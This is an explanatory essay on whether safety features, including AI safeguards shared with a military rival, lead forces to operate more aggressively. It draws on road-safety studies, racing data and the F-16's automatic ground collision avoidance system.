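# Risk compensation in military forces: do safety features, including AI safeguards given to a rival, lead to more aggressive operations?

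## What is risk compensation, and why does it bear on sharing safety technology with a rival?

Risk compensation means taking more risks because a safety measure has made them less dangerous. A driver with better brakes may follow the car ahead more closely, and a pilot whose aircraft can pull itself out of a dive may fly nearer the ground. In civilian life, the usual worry is that this behaviour offsets some of the safety gain. A country that shares safety technology with a military rival has the further worry that the rival's forces will operate more aggressively against it.

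*How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security*, a January 2025 commentary from the American research organisation RAND, applies the argument to artificial intelligence. RAND warned that giving Chinese organisations the technology of "seatbelts and brakes" could help them "drive faster and more dangerously". Developers and armed forces hold back AI they cannot rely on. If it becomes more robust and easier to control, they are more likely to use it where failure is costly and strategic advantage is at stake. RAND saw three ways this could hurt the United States. China could become a stronger competitor. Its forces could field AI that was a little safer but still unreliable in places where a malfunction might start a crisis. Wider use could also lead to a catastrophic accident that spread beyond China's borders.

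RAND did not conclude that Washington should refuse to engage, since unsafe AI in China endangers Americans too. It recalled that the United States had shared permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone without a code from arming a nuclear weapon, with the Soviet Union, but had withheld them from Pakistan for fear that Pakistan would keep its weapons at higher readiness. RAND advised favoring subjects such as risk management and incident reporting over technical methods, though it granted that some of these subjects could have the same seatbelt effect. It also considered the objection that China's skilled researchers will eventually find most of the techniques themselves, and replied that a lead of even some months could matter, especially if progress speeds up. That reply is stronger for capabilities than for safeguards, because a rival without a safeguard may be running less safe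 systems during those months. RAND's whole case rests on an analogy and one nuclear precedent, and it did not estimate how large the seatbelt effect would be.

The choice has since become a practical one. In July 2026, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) urged the two governments to use their proposed AI dialogue for a modest exchange of technical best practices on shared problems, including reliability failures. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported that by September the two countries had agreed to keep talking and had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Presidents Trump and Xi then ended a two-day summit in Washington without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy,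 2026). RAND's objection applies more strongly to the exchange of best practices than to the alert system, because advice on reliability could make a failing AI system more usable, while an alert warns a government of the failure but does little to fix it.

### Risk compensation, moral hazard and overtrust

The economist Sam Peltzman gave the idea its best-known form in a 1975 study of the American car safety standards of the late 1960s. He treated safety as a good that drivers could trade for "driving intensity", and concluded that the standards had not reduced deaths overall. *Give PrEP a chance*, a paper on HIV prevention, notes that later work proved his results wrong. Drivers may still take more risks in safer cars, even though his numbers were wrong.

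The offset is the share of a safety measure's expected benefit that is lost because people change their behaviour. Suppose, with invented figures, that a force loses ten aircraft a year in one kind of accident, and that a new device would prevent eight of those losses if crews flew as before. But crews start flying lower, and the force loses five aircraft a year rather than two. The device saves five aircraft instead of eight, so the offset is three eighths, or 37.5%. The offset would be 100% if losses stayed at ten, and 125% if they rose to twelve, in which case the device would have increased accidents. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* describes a hypothetical case of full offset among AI companies, in which the systems they deploy some years after a breakthrough are just as risky as those they deployed before it.

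Some writers have gone further and treated it as normal for people to offset the whole safety gain. Under the risk homeostasis hypothesis, people have a preferred level of perceived risk and adjust their behaviour until they return to it. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn*, a study of distancing during the COVID-19 pandemic, distinguishes this psychological claim from risk compensation, which requires only that a behaviour that lowers the chance of harm leads to another that raises it. People did come closer to someone in a mask, but the compensation was at best partial. An air force can also compensate partly without having a preferred level of danger, because low flying has military value and is now less dangerous.

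Moral hazard is taking more risk because someone else will bear the harm. A firm may neglect its sprinklers because its insurer will pay for a fire, and a small state may provoke its neighbour because a stronger ally has promised to fight for it. Risk compensation is taking more risk because the harm has become less likely, even though the person taking the risk may still suffer it. An example is a pilot who flies lower because the aircraft has a good recovery system. The two concerns often appear together, as in *A critical examination of the climate engineering moral hazard* (Reynolds, 2015), which finds the general empirical evidence for them inconclusive.

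Military AI can involve some of both. When a system malfunctions, its owner suffers part of the harm, and neighbours and opponents may suffer the rest. A government that counts only its own losses will therefore run more risk than one that counts everybody's. But this difference exists even without a safeguard, and a safeguard that makes malfunctions less likely does not by itself shift the harm onto others.

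Overtrust, by contrast, is the mistaken belief that a device protects more than it does. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people come to rely on machines, defines it as poor calibration in which trust exceeds the system's capabilities. The US Army's Patriot air defence system is a military example. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries were involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In two of them, the system misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people died. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, attributes the operators' excessive trust to guidance that favoured automatic operation, rote training, and Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War. In some of the incidents, the system was in a semi-automatic mode, and a human operator confirmed the engagement of a misidentified track.

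If users learned the true reliability of their equipment, overtrust would shrink but risk compensation would remain, because it can rest on an accurate belief that the activity has become safer. In real cases the two are usually mixed. The Army deliberately favored Patriot's automatic mode, partly because it was faster, and operators' unwarranted trust in the system made that choice more dangerous.

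### How a safety feature strengthens a force

Direct saving means that a force that crashes less has more aircraft and trained crews, even if nobody changes how they fly. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System has saved 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The software takes over a fighter and pulls it up just before it would hit the ground. To the extent that those pilots flew as they would have without it, the air force kept them and their aircraft with no added aggression.

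Risk compensation begins when the force uses the same aircraft differently. The force may widen the operational envelope, the range of speeds, heights, weather, places and tasks in which it is willing to use a system. It may also raise its tempo, or how quickly it can decide, act and act again. Commanders can make these changes openly, for example by lowering the minimum height for training flights, or crews can make them without a change in the rules.

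Safety features can also have an adoption effect, in which a force fields a system it had held back as too unsafe, or gives a system a task it had withheld for that reason. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives a civilian example, observing that if engineers could not build planes that reliably stayed in the air, we would expect people not to fly, rather than constant crashes. Making a system safer can thus lead to accidents where there had been none, even if no one becomes more careless. The offset cannot measure this effect, because a system that is not in use has no accidents for a safeguard to prevent. The expected benefit with behaviour unchanged is therefore zero, and the share of it lost to changed behaviour cannot be calculated.

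RAND's argument moves between risk compensation and the adoption effect, but only risk compensation is a change in how people behave with a system they already have. Driving faster is risk compensation, and so is keeping existing nuclear weapons at higher readiness. Putting AI into strategic roles because it has become more controllable is mostly adoption. The behaviour of pilots in a fighter they already flew is therefore evidence about risk compensation, but much weaker evidence about whether a general staff would hand target selection to software it had previously distrusted.

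Sharing safety technology can also help a rival without changing its appetite for risk, because some safety methods improve performance or teach the recipient something it can use elsewhere. RAND gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a system towards outputs that human raters prefer and works as well for the values of the Chinese Communist Party as for American ones. A test of how well an AI can attack computer networks could also help to train it to attack them. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) lists the advance of dangerous capabilities and the loss of sensitive information as risks of joint research that vary in size with the area of work. Choosing carefully what to share can reduce these risks, but it does not prevent risk compensation, which can occur even when a safeguard reveals nothing and does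 only what its designers intended.

### What different safety features do

Safety features differ in how much freedom they leave the user. Auto GCAS recovers the aircraft when a crash is imminent and otherwise leaves the flying to the pilot. Flight envelope protection limits the pilot by blocking manoeuvres that would exceed aerodynamic or structural limits. The F-16's flight computer, for example, caps how tightly the aircraft can turn. Identification friend or foe informs an air defence crew by sending an electronic query to which friendly aircraft reply. Permissive action links restrict who may use a weapon. An ejection seat reduces the harm after something has gone wrong, by saving the pilot but not the aircraft.

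Whether a safety device limits its user or mainly informs them depends partly on its design. CSET contrasts the "hard" limits in Airbus airliners, which the pilot cannot exceed, with the "soft" limits in Boeing's, which warn the pilot but give way if the pilot insists. Both designs use the same knowledge about when an aircraft will stall.

Risk compensation should be strongest when a feature rescues the user or reduces the harm, because the user can still make every dangerous choice and now risks less by doing so. A feature that limits the user's actions rules out the worst choices, but a pilot who knows that the computer will intervene before a stall can still pull hard right up to that point without watching the margin. Better information might lead a battery crew to hold its fire, or to shoot sooner because it is surer of the target. A lock on a warhead doesn't change the weapon's power,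 but it may change how many weapons a government is willing to keep ready. These are inferences from how the devices work, and actual forces may behave differently.

### Fewer accidents and greater fighting strength

A safety feature can help a rival fight better even if it doesn't reduce the rival's accidents. With no offset, the force in the earlier example, which loses ten aircraft a year, keeps eight more aircraft and flies as before. With an offset of 37.5%, it keeps five more and its crews also fly lower, which may make them harder to shoot down. At 100%, it has as many accidents as before and has used the entire safety gain to fly lower. Above 100%, it loses more aircraft than before but may still be stronger in war, if the advantage of flying low outweighs the losses. A small offset would reassure a road-safety official, but it should reassure the force's opponent less, because the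 opponent faces a stronger enemy even when the offset is zero.

Accidents also differ in how much they matter to an outsider. If a fighter hits a hillside on a training flight, the loss usually falls on its own air force, but an AI system that mistakes an exercise for an attack endangers both sides. Shared risk is the chance of an accident that harms both rivals. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), which models races between states to deploy new technology, gives inadvertent crisis escalation and uncontrolled proliferation as examples. The self-interested case for making a rival safer depends on reducing shared risk.

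Of RAND's three harms, a more formidable China concerns fighting strength, and direct savings from the safeguard could cause it even if Chinese forces became no bolder. The other two, a crisis and an accident that crosses borders, concern shared risk. For these, the argument needs a much stronger premise, that the additional use adds more danger than the safeguard removes.

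## When is a safety gain spent on harder use instead of fewer accidents?

Whether the extra use adds more danger than the safeguard removes depends largely on what the operator gains by pushing harder. In a simple model, an operator (a driver, pilot or squadron commander) chooses an intensity of use, x. For a pilot, a higher x might mean flying lower or faster, or taking off in worse weather. Greater intensity brings more benefit but also an expected accident loss of x²/s, where s is the quality of the safety device. Doubling the intensity therefore quadruples the expected loss, while doubling the device's quality halves it at any given intensity. The operator picks the x that maximizes benefit minus expected loss. The device then improves from s = 1 to s = 2.

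### How far the operator pushes

Suppose using a device at intensity x brings a benefit of 2x and accident losses of x²/s, where s is the device's safety level. Each extra unit of intensity adds 2 to the benefit, while losses rise at a rate of 2x/s. The operator increases intensity until the two rates are equal, at x = s. With the old device (s = 1), x is 1 and accident losses are 1. With the new one (s = 2), x is 2 and accident losses are 2²/2, or 2. Losses have doubled because the safer device led the operator to push harder, but the operator is still right to do so, since the benefit has risen from 2 to 4.

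Often, though, each increase in intensity adds less benefit than the last. The first few hundred feet of descent may hide an aircraft from most radars, and the next hundred may add little. A benefit of 2·ln x, where ln is the natural logarithm, has this shape because its marginal value, 2/x, falls as x rises. The operator raises intensity until 2/x equals the marginal accident cost, 2x/s, so x is the square root of s. When s rises from 1 to 2, intensity rises from 1 to 1.41 and the accident cost stays at 1.

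Something other than accidents may also hold the operator back. Suppose the benefit is again 2x, but fuel, standing orders or the pilot's tolerance of g-forces keep x at or below 1.2. The operator would choose 2 without that limit but has to stop at 1.2, so the accident cost falls to 1.2²/2, or 0.72.

If behaviour had not changed, the new device would have cut the accident cost from 1 to 0.5 every time. That gives the offset in each case:

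| Benefit of intensity | Intensity, before and after | Accident cost, before and after | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1 → 2 | 1 → 2 | 300% |
| 2·ln x | 1 → 1.41 | 1 → 1 | 100% |
| 2x, with x capped at 1.2 | 1 → 1.2 | 1 → 0.72 | 44% |

Intensity rises in all three cases, so a fall in accidents does not mean that operations are unchanged. Under the cap, a safety office would record a 28% drop in accident costs while crews operated 20% harder. Detecting the harder use would require measuring heights, speeds and weather limits as well as crashes. Intensity stays the same only if a limit was already holding it at that level, if greater intensity has no value, or if the operator does not know that the device works.

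The operator in this model knows exactly how good the device is. With a benefit of 2x, an operator who believed that s was 3 when it was really 2 would choose an intensity of 3 and suffer an accident cost of 4.5. Benefit minus cost would then be 1.5, compared with 2 for an operator with an accurate belief. Overtrust combined with risk compensation therefore leaves the operator worse off than risk compensation alone. The model also leaves out an opponent who reacts, which is covered in "Can making a technology safer raise the danger both rivals face?"

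### What a force gains if nobody changes behaviour

Direct saving needs a separate calculation because it occurs even when x does not change. In an invented example, each sortie (one flight by one aircraft) carries a 0.5% chance of loss to enemy action and a 0.5% chance of loss to an accident. The total is 1%, so an aircraft lasts 100 sorties on average. If a safety device cuts the accident risk to 0.1%, the total falls to 0.6% and the average rises to 167 sorties. Each aircraft then provides two-thirds more flying without any pilot taking extra risk.

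This matters less when the enemy shoots down more aircraft. With no enemy, the same device would extend an aircraft's average life from 200 sorties to 1,000, but against an enemy who shoots down 5% of aircraft per sortie, the increase would be only from about 18 sorties to just under 20.

Crews might instead use the device to fly lower until accidents were back at 0.5%, and the lower flying might cut losses to enemy fire to 0.1%. An aircraft would again last 167 sorties, two-thirds longer than before the device. The accident records would show no improvement, but the opponent would face crews who flew more aggressively.

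### Car safety standards and seat belts

Nearly all the careful measurement of offsets comes from roads and racetracks. Peltzman's theory, that drivers trade safety for driving intensity, was close to the model above. The theory does not predict how much of a safety gain drivers will trade away, as Vrolix (2006) points out in a Belgian literature review, *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*. Peltzman inferred a full offset from American accident records for 1947 to 1972. He used the years before regulation to project the death rate without the new standards, which covered seat belts, dual brakes, energy-absorbing steering columns and several other features. The actual death rate was no lower than the projection. Deaths had also shifted from drivers towards pedestrians, and accidents that damaged only property had increased, which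 is the pattern harder driving would produce.

That method depends on the projection, and if the projection is too low, good regulations look useless. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, contrasted the result with other research that had found large reductions in deaths among people inside cars. Reanalysis found numerous errors in the data, and the model failed to predict death rates even for years before the regulations. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated the basic model with richer data and found that the standards had saved lives, with little or no offset. Crandall and Graham, whose 1984 study Vrolix summarises, extended the series to 1981 and allowed for car weight, truck traffic and the share of driving on rural roads. They found some extra deaths among pedestrians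 and cyclists, but far too few to offset the lives saved inside cars.

Seat-belt laws offered a cleaner test because belts cannot protect pedestrians. If belted drivers become careless, deaths outside the car should rise, and early results were consistent with this. Harvey and Durbin estimated that after Britain made belts compulsory in 1983, casualties among car drivers fell by 23%, while deaths rose by 7.8% among pedestrians and 13.4% among cyclists, though they did not rule out other causes. Evans and Graham, using data from 50 American states, found that deaths inside cars fell by about 8%, roughly as engineers had predicted, and deaths outside them rose somewhat.

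Cohen and Einav's *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (2003) explained two ways such studies could go wrong. Comparing one country before and after a law picks up everything else that changed at the same time. Studies that used actual belt wearing could link belts to deaths they did not cause, because people are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous. Cohen and Einav assembled belt-use figures for every state and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997, and isolated the changes in belt use that the laws had produced. When laws raised belt use, deaths inside cars fell, while deaths outside them showed no statistically significant change. Cohen and Einav could reproduce some of the older evidence of compensation with the older method, but it disappeared once they corrected for who chooses to wear a belt.

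They also estimated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save about 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, well below the government's figure of 5,536. That gap need not be an offset, because cautious people tend to put on belts first, and a government that assumes everyone benefits equally will get the number wrong even if nobody drives differently.

Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, replicated the study and added 22 years of data. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt reduced deaths inside cars by 5 to 9%, and the main estimates again showed no effect on deaths outside cars. However, when they weighted states by population, upgrading from a weaker law to a stronger one was associated with more deaths outside cars in three of four versions of the analysis.

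Pedestrian deaths measure driving behaviour only indirectly, and more direct observations are mixed. When Newfoundland brought in a seat-belt law, belt use rose from 16% to 77%, but speeds, following distances and behaviour at junctions changed no more than in Nova Scotia, which had no such law. On a 105-kilometre motorway route in the Netherlands, however, Janssen found that people who normally drove unbelted went faster when he had them wear belts, and a follow-up found that they also followed other cars more closely. Streff and Geller found that go-kart drivers also sped up when they put on a belt after driving without one. Drivers seem to respond most when they can compare driving with and without a belt. The effect is real, but in ordinary traffic it appears too small to show up reliably in the death figures.

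### Wilde's constant risk and the Munich taxis

The psychologist Gerald Wilde made a much stronger claim than Peltzman's theory required. His risk homeostasis hypothesis holds that drivers always return to the level of risk they accept, and that a country's long-run accident rate depends on how much risk its people will tolerate. Under this hypothesis, measures that don't change that level, such as better brakes or wider roads, can reduce accidents only temporarily.

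In the intensity model, risk stays constant when the benefit is logarithmic. With a benefit of 2·ln x, the accident cost is 1 whatever the value of s, so even a device ten times as good would not reduce it. This result depends on the exact shape of the benefit. If returns shrink more slowly, a better device raises accident costs, and if they shrink faster, it lowers them. Constant risk is therefore a special case, and Wilde needed some reason to think that it always holds.

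His best-known example is Sweden's 1967 switch from driving on the left to driving on the right. Deaths and injuries dropped at once, and accident rates returned to their earlier level over about a year. Drivers took more care when the roads felt strange, which shows that people respond to perceived danger, as risk compensation also predicts. But the switch had not made the roads permanently safer, so drivers had no lasting safety gain to offset with riskier driving.

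*Improved safety through improved technical measures* describes a test of the claim in Munich. Aschenbrenner and Biehl randomly assigned taxi drivers to cars with or without anti-lock brakes, which stop the wheels from locking so that the driver can still steer while braking hard. Working from Wilde's theory, they predicted that the brakes would not reduce accidents. They collected accident data from 1981 to 1983, and measurements of acceleration and behaviour in 1985 and 1986. According to Vrolix, the taxis with anti-lock brakes had slightly more accidents, though the difference was not statistically significant. Their drivers went faster, turned more sharply, kept to their lanes less accurately and created more situations in which somebody had to act quickly to avoid a collision. A further year of records showed no overall difference in accident rates, but the taxis with anti-lock brakes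 had more accidents on slippery roads, where the brakes should have helped most.

The taxi study is the strongest civilian evidence for a large offset, because the drivers did not choose their brakes and the researchers measured the driving itself. It is weaker evidence that the offset was exactly 100%, because an earlier German forecast had predicted a reduction in severe crashes of only 10 to 15%, and a study of one taxi fleet could easily miss a small remaining benefit by chance. Some of the effect also came from overtrust, since one of the six mechanisms that Aschenbrenner and Biehl identified was that drivers overestimated their safety in certain conditions.

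Accident totals for anti-lock brakes can mislead in another way. Evans and Gerrish found that on wet American roads, cars with the brakes were 32% less likely to run into the vehicle ahead but 30% more likely to be hit from behind. Better braking could explain the second figure without any recklessness, because the vehicle behind may not be able to stop as quickly. Here too, observed behaviour is more informative. In Oslo, taxis with anti-lock brakes followed the car in front at an average gap of 2.2 seconds, against 2.8 seconds for those without, although the drivers were not randomly assigned.

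Most reviewers accept that road users adapt to some safety measures but reject the idea that this adaptation always cancels the safety gain. According to Vrolix, the Norwegian researcher Rune Elvik objected that Wilde never explained in detail how people set their accepted level of risk or how to measure it. This makes the theory hard to refute. American road deaths per person more than halved between the 1960s and 2012, but a defender of Wilde can always answer that Americans had come to accept less risk. Evans and Graham rejected the idea of constant risk on the narrower ground that deaths inside cars had fallen about as much as the engineering of seat belts implied. Full compensation would have left those deaths unchanged.

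### Racing drivers and driver assistance

Racing is closer to combat than commuting is, because both involve highly skilled people who gain a great deal from beating an opponent. It is also easier to study. Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, used records from NASCAR, the American stock-car series, where the cars are similar, safety equipment is compulsory and races rarely take place in the rain. Their main result, according to Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers' Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015), was that between 1972 and 1993 a car that was 10% safer led to about 2% more reckless driving. Accidents rose and injuries fell. If 10% safer means 10% fewer injuries per accident, and 2% more recklessness means 2% more accidents, then injuries fell by about 8% instead of 10%, an offset of a little under a fifth. Sobel and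 Nesbit also followed five long-serving drivers to check that changes in who was racing had not produced the result, and found the same tendency.

The response was much larger in Formula One. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior* estimates that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average, an offset of about 100%. Drivers responded most to changes in their chance of surviving a crash. Even among professionals with a strong motive to win, the offset has ranged from under a fifth of the safety gain to all of it, and it would be rash to apply either number to fighter pilots.

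Harder use can also put other people at risk. Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, found that a major NASCAR safety rule led to more accidents on the track and more risk to spectators and pit crews, whom the rule did not protect. When a safeguard belongs to a military rival, this is the more worrying pattern, because the safeguard can protect the rival well and still increase the danger to everyone nearby.

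In 2021, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, studied adaptive cruise control, which holds a chosen speed and slows the car when traffic ahead slows. Streetsblog's *Study Drivers Mostly Use Cruise Control to Speed* (2021) reported that drivers were 24% more likely to break the speed limit when using it. According to Bellon (2021), writing for Reuters, the researchers calculated the added crash risk statistically and did not observe more crashes, and they left open whether the system's quicker reactions would make up for the speed. It is also uncertain whether the drivers sped because they felt safer. Cruise control makes a high speed effortless to hold, and a device can lead to harder use simply by making it less tiring.

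More recent field studies suggest that the response depends on the feature. iHLS's *Not All Driver Assistance Systems Improve Behavior Equally, Study Finds* (2025) reports that researchers at the University of Texas and two other universities analysed driving data from nearly 200,000 vehicles sold in 2018 and 2019. They found that the effects of blind-spot detection on speeding and hard braking over time contrasted with those of lane-departure and forward-collision warnings. An average offset for "driver assistance" would hide that difference. Trials that follow individual drivers closely are far smaller. Khattak, Brijs and colleagues (2025) had eighteen drivers in Belgium and fourteen in Vietnam.

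Drivers using partial automation, which both steers and controls speed, may use the safety gain to watch the road less instead of driving faster. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* reports on a four-week trial in which many people new to the technology changed their behaviour as they got used to it. In one group, drivers were quicker to start looking at and handling other things, possibly because they drove mostly in conditions that suited the system. While a driver may use the spare attention to look at a phone, a pilot could use it to find a target. That would add to fighting strength, but measurements of speed or altitude would not show it.

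### When compensation is likely, in the cockpit and at headquarters

Four conditions described by James Hedlund, an injury-prevention specialist who reviewed the debate in a 2000 lecture, help explain why these results differ. He argued that people are likely to compensate for a safety measure if they notice it, it affects them, they have a motive to change their behavior and they are free to do so. Munich's taxi drivers felt their brakes working, earned more by driving faster and had nobody beside them to object. A habitual belt wearer meets few of these conditions, because the belt feels the same every day and the driver often gains little by speeding.

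Two factors on Elvik's list, which Vrolix also sets out, matter for aircraft. People are more likely to become less careful if they were already holding back because of the danger that the device removes, as drivers do on a narrow road before it is widened. They are also more likely to respond to measures that prevent accidents than to measures that make accidents less harmful, partly because drivers constantly feel the effect of better brakes but get no feedback from an airbag. This gives less reason to expect a strong response to harm-reducing equipment such as an ejection seat, although the Formula One drivers, who knew very well how likely they were to die in a crash, are a counterexample.

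A combat pilot meets some of Hedlund's conditions more fully than others. On an ordinary flight, the pilot notices almost nothing of a system that takes over only in the last moments before a crash, and so learns its value from training and from colleagues it has saved. The system certainly affects the pilot, whose life is at stake. The motive to take more risk is strong in war, if flying lower or pressing an attack for longer decides whether the pilot hits the target or is shot down, and weaker on a training flight. The pilot also has more discretion in combat than in peacetime, when minimum heights, instructors and recorded flight data are restraints. Peacetime flying, which is the easiest to study, may therefore understate how much extra risk pilots would take in a war.

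A commander learns how well the device works from loss rates across a whole fleet, not from using it. This takes longer but may give the commander a more accurate belief than any one pilot could form. The device also affects the commander by leaving more aircraft for the next operation. The largest difference is that the commander has more freedom, because he or she writes many of the rules that restrain the pilot. In the capped version of the model, the accident cost fell to 0.72 because something held intensity at 1.2. If that was a minimum-height rule, and the commander abolishes it once the device is shown to work, intensity rises to 2 and the accident cost rises to 2. A study of pilots under the old rule would have found an offset of 44%, but the offset after the rule was abolished would be 300%.

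Whether a commander has a motive to allow lower flying depends on what superiors reward. In peacetime, a commander whose career suffers for every crash has good reason to keep the old height limit and have fewer accidents. In a war, the same commander answers for missed targets and aircraft shot down, and may decide that the safety gain is better used to fly lower.

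## Do pilots fly more aggressively with automatic ground collision avoidance?

The US Air Force's installation of Auto GCAS in its newer F-16s, which began in September 2014, is the closest military parallel to the Munich taxi study. The pilots had good reason to notice the system. Controlled flight into terrain, in which a working aircraft hits the ground, accounts for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024). Some of the pilots who died had blacked out in a hard turn, while others had lost their sense of which way was up or stared at a target for too long.

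Unlike the Munich researchers, who assigned antilock brakes at random and measured the driving, the studies of Auto GCAS report only what pilots said and felt about the system. This makes it easier to show that Auto GCAS saves lives than to show how it affects the way people fly.

### From terrain map to pull-up

Before takeoff, the pilot loads a digital map of terrain heights. In flight, satellite and inertial navigation locate the aircraft on this map, and the software builds a side-on profile of the highest ground ahead. It also keeps recalculating the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began at that moment. The autopilot takes over only when this path touches the profile, then rolls the wings level and pulls up at about 5 g, or five times the normal force of gravity (Fabara, 2012, *Keeping the warfighter safe*). Once the aircraft is clear of the ground, the pilot regains control.

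Earlier systems relied on height above the ground, which works poorly for fighters because a fast, steep dive needs far more room for recovery than a shallow one. Auto GCAS instead uses the time left before a recovery must begin. The F-22's system kept the automatic pull-up but replaced the terrain scan with a preset altitude, according to Air Force Magazine.

Pilots can stop the manoeuvre or switch the system off, and a separate control lets a disoriented pilot start the recovery by hand. Pilots can also pull up harder than the autopilot does. The first pilot whom Auto GCAS saved was conscious and pulled 7 g instead of 5, levelling out about 1,300 feet higher than the autopilot alone would have. But interfering in the wrong direction is dangerous. NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, quotes NASA's Mark Skoog on test flights in which aircraft lost hundreds of feet of height because of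 a 0.3-second override.

The developers worked to three rules, which Shapiro sets out in *Point of Recovery* in order of priority:

1. Do no harm. The system must not make the aircraft depart from controlled flight, exceed the limits of aircraft or pilot, or put either in danger.
2. Do not impede. It must stay in the background while the pilot flies at low level, attacks ground targets, dogfights or keeps close formation.
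3. Avoid collision.

Preventing crashes is the purpose of the system, but it ranks last among the rules. The engineers preferred missing an occasional rescue to interrupting an attack. (They call a similar arrangement runtime assurance when the monitor overrides software instead of a pilot.) The second rule matters for risk compensation because it deliberately preserves the pilot's freedom to fly close to the ground. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) note in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* that the design assumes pilots will fly just as they did before they had the system. The software does not enforce that assumption.

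### How test flights set the moment of takeover

To follow the second rule, the engineers had to know how close to the ground pilots would willingly fly. In flight tests that began in 1997, run jointly with Sweden, pilots flew towards the ground in various conditions and pulled up when they were no longer comfortable. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. The engineers measured the time between each pull-up and the last moment at which a hard recovery would still clear the ground. Niedober, Ho and colleagues (2014), in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, report that this gap was about 1.5 seconds. Pilots would regard a system as a nuisance if it took over more than 1.5 seconds before that last moment.

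The engineers gave up on warnings because only an automatic recovery can wait until the 1.5-second limit. An alert pilot needs at least 2 seconds to react to a warning and begin a proper recovery, so a warning that leaves enough time always comes before the limit, when the pilot still thinks everything is under control.

Accounts differ on when the system takes over. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust* (Koltai, Ho and colleagues, 2014) gives 1.5 seconds as the trigger. Amy Burns, who managed the programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory, told Air Force Magazine that 1.5 seconds was the pilots' own limit and that the system activates with 0.25 to 0.8 seconds left.

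Niedober and colleagues explain how the two figures fit together. The terrain map, the navigation sensors and the predicted recovery path all contain errors, so the system has to act somewhat before the last possible moment. The engineers treated the pilots' 1.5 seconds as the upper limit for this margin. A takeover at 0.25 to 0.8 seconds is within that limit, and the 1.5 seconds in Koltai's paper is best understood as the earliest acceptable takeover, not the usual one. Air Force Magazine also describes the 1.5 seconds as time before impact, but Niedober and colleagues more precisely measure it to the last moment when recovery is possible, which comes before impact.

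### How much lower a pilot could go

A bolder pilot could use up the margin between 1.5 seconds and 0.25 to 0.8 seconds. An aircraft flying at 300 metres per second (about 580 knots) in a 30-degree dive loses 150 metres of height every second (300 × sin 30°), so a pilot who gives up one second of margin can go 150 metres lower.

The pull-up itself also takes height. At a constant speed v, a pull of n g out of a dive at angle γ uses up (v²/g) × ln[(n − cos γ)/(n − 1)], where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a 5-g pull in this example, that is about 300 metres, leaving out the time the aircraft needs to roll level and build up to 5 g. The heights are then as follows:

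| Time left when the pull-up begins | Height at that moment | Lowest height reached |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 seconds (pilots' own limit) | 525 m | 225 m |
| 0.8 seconds (earliest usual takeover) | 420 m | 120 m |
| 0.25 seconds (latest usual takeover) | 340 m | 40 m |

A pilot who dived to the point where the system takes over could go between 105 and 185 metres lower than one who kept to the old limit, and would have up to 1.25 more seconds to aim or fire. The danger is greater in faster, steeper dives. *In the Seat With AGCAS* (Jaros, 2016) describes a 2016 rescue in which a student pilot who had blacked out fell 2,040 feet in just under two seconds, or more than 300 metres a second, in a dive of about 55 degrees.

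But few pilots would want to use the whole margin. If the autopilot takes over during an attack, the attack ends and the aircraft climbs when its pilot may least want to be seen. Pilots would be more tempted to use part of the margin, perhaps half a second, knowing that a misjudgement would now spoil the attack rather than kill them. In this example, half a second would gain them 75 metres.

### Ground collisions before and after 2014

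Between 1992 and 2004, the US Air Force had 34 ground-collision accidents in F-16s, which killed 24 people. Engineers had tried to prevent such crashes since the F-16 entered service, and had given it six different warning systems before Auto GCAS. Burns said the accident rate per flight hour had not changed despite these systems. A study the Pentagon commissioned in 2005 and 2006 to make the case for Auto GCAS reached the same conclusion.

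The developers blame the warnings. An unconscious pilot can't respond to one, and a disoriented pilot may respond wrongly. The warnings also came too early so often that pilots ignored them or switched the systems off.

The accident rate would also have stayed the same if pilots had relied on the warning and flown low enough to offset its entire safety benefit. The developers' explanation is better, because pilots don't rely on a warning they have switched off, and a warning can fail to wake a pilot even if flying habits haven't changed. But neither explanation rests on records of how low F-16 pilots flew in those years, so some compensation may have occurred.

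Auto GCAS has done much better. Lockheed Martin credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, the highest published tally, while the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Before the system entered service, the Air Force projected from past accident rates that it would save 10 people and 14 aircraft over the remaining life of the F-16. It has already saved more pilots than projected, but that doesn't necessarily mean pilots now get into trouble more often, because the projection presumably left out pilots who would have ejected, whereas the tally includes everyone aboard. The number of aircraft is a fairer comparison, and it is still below the projection, although the F-16 has years of service left.

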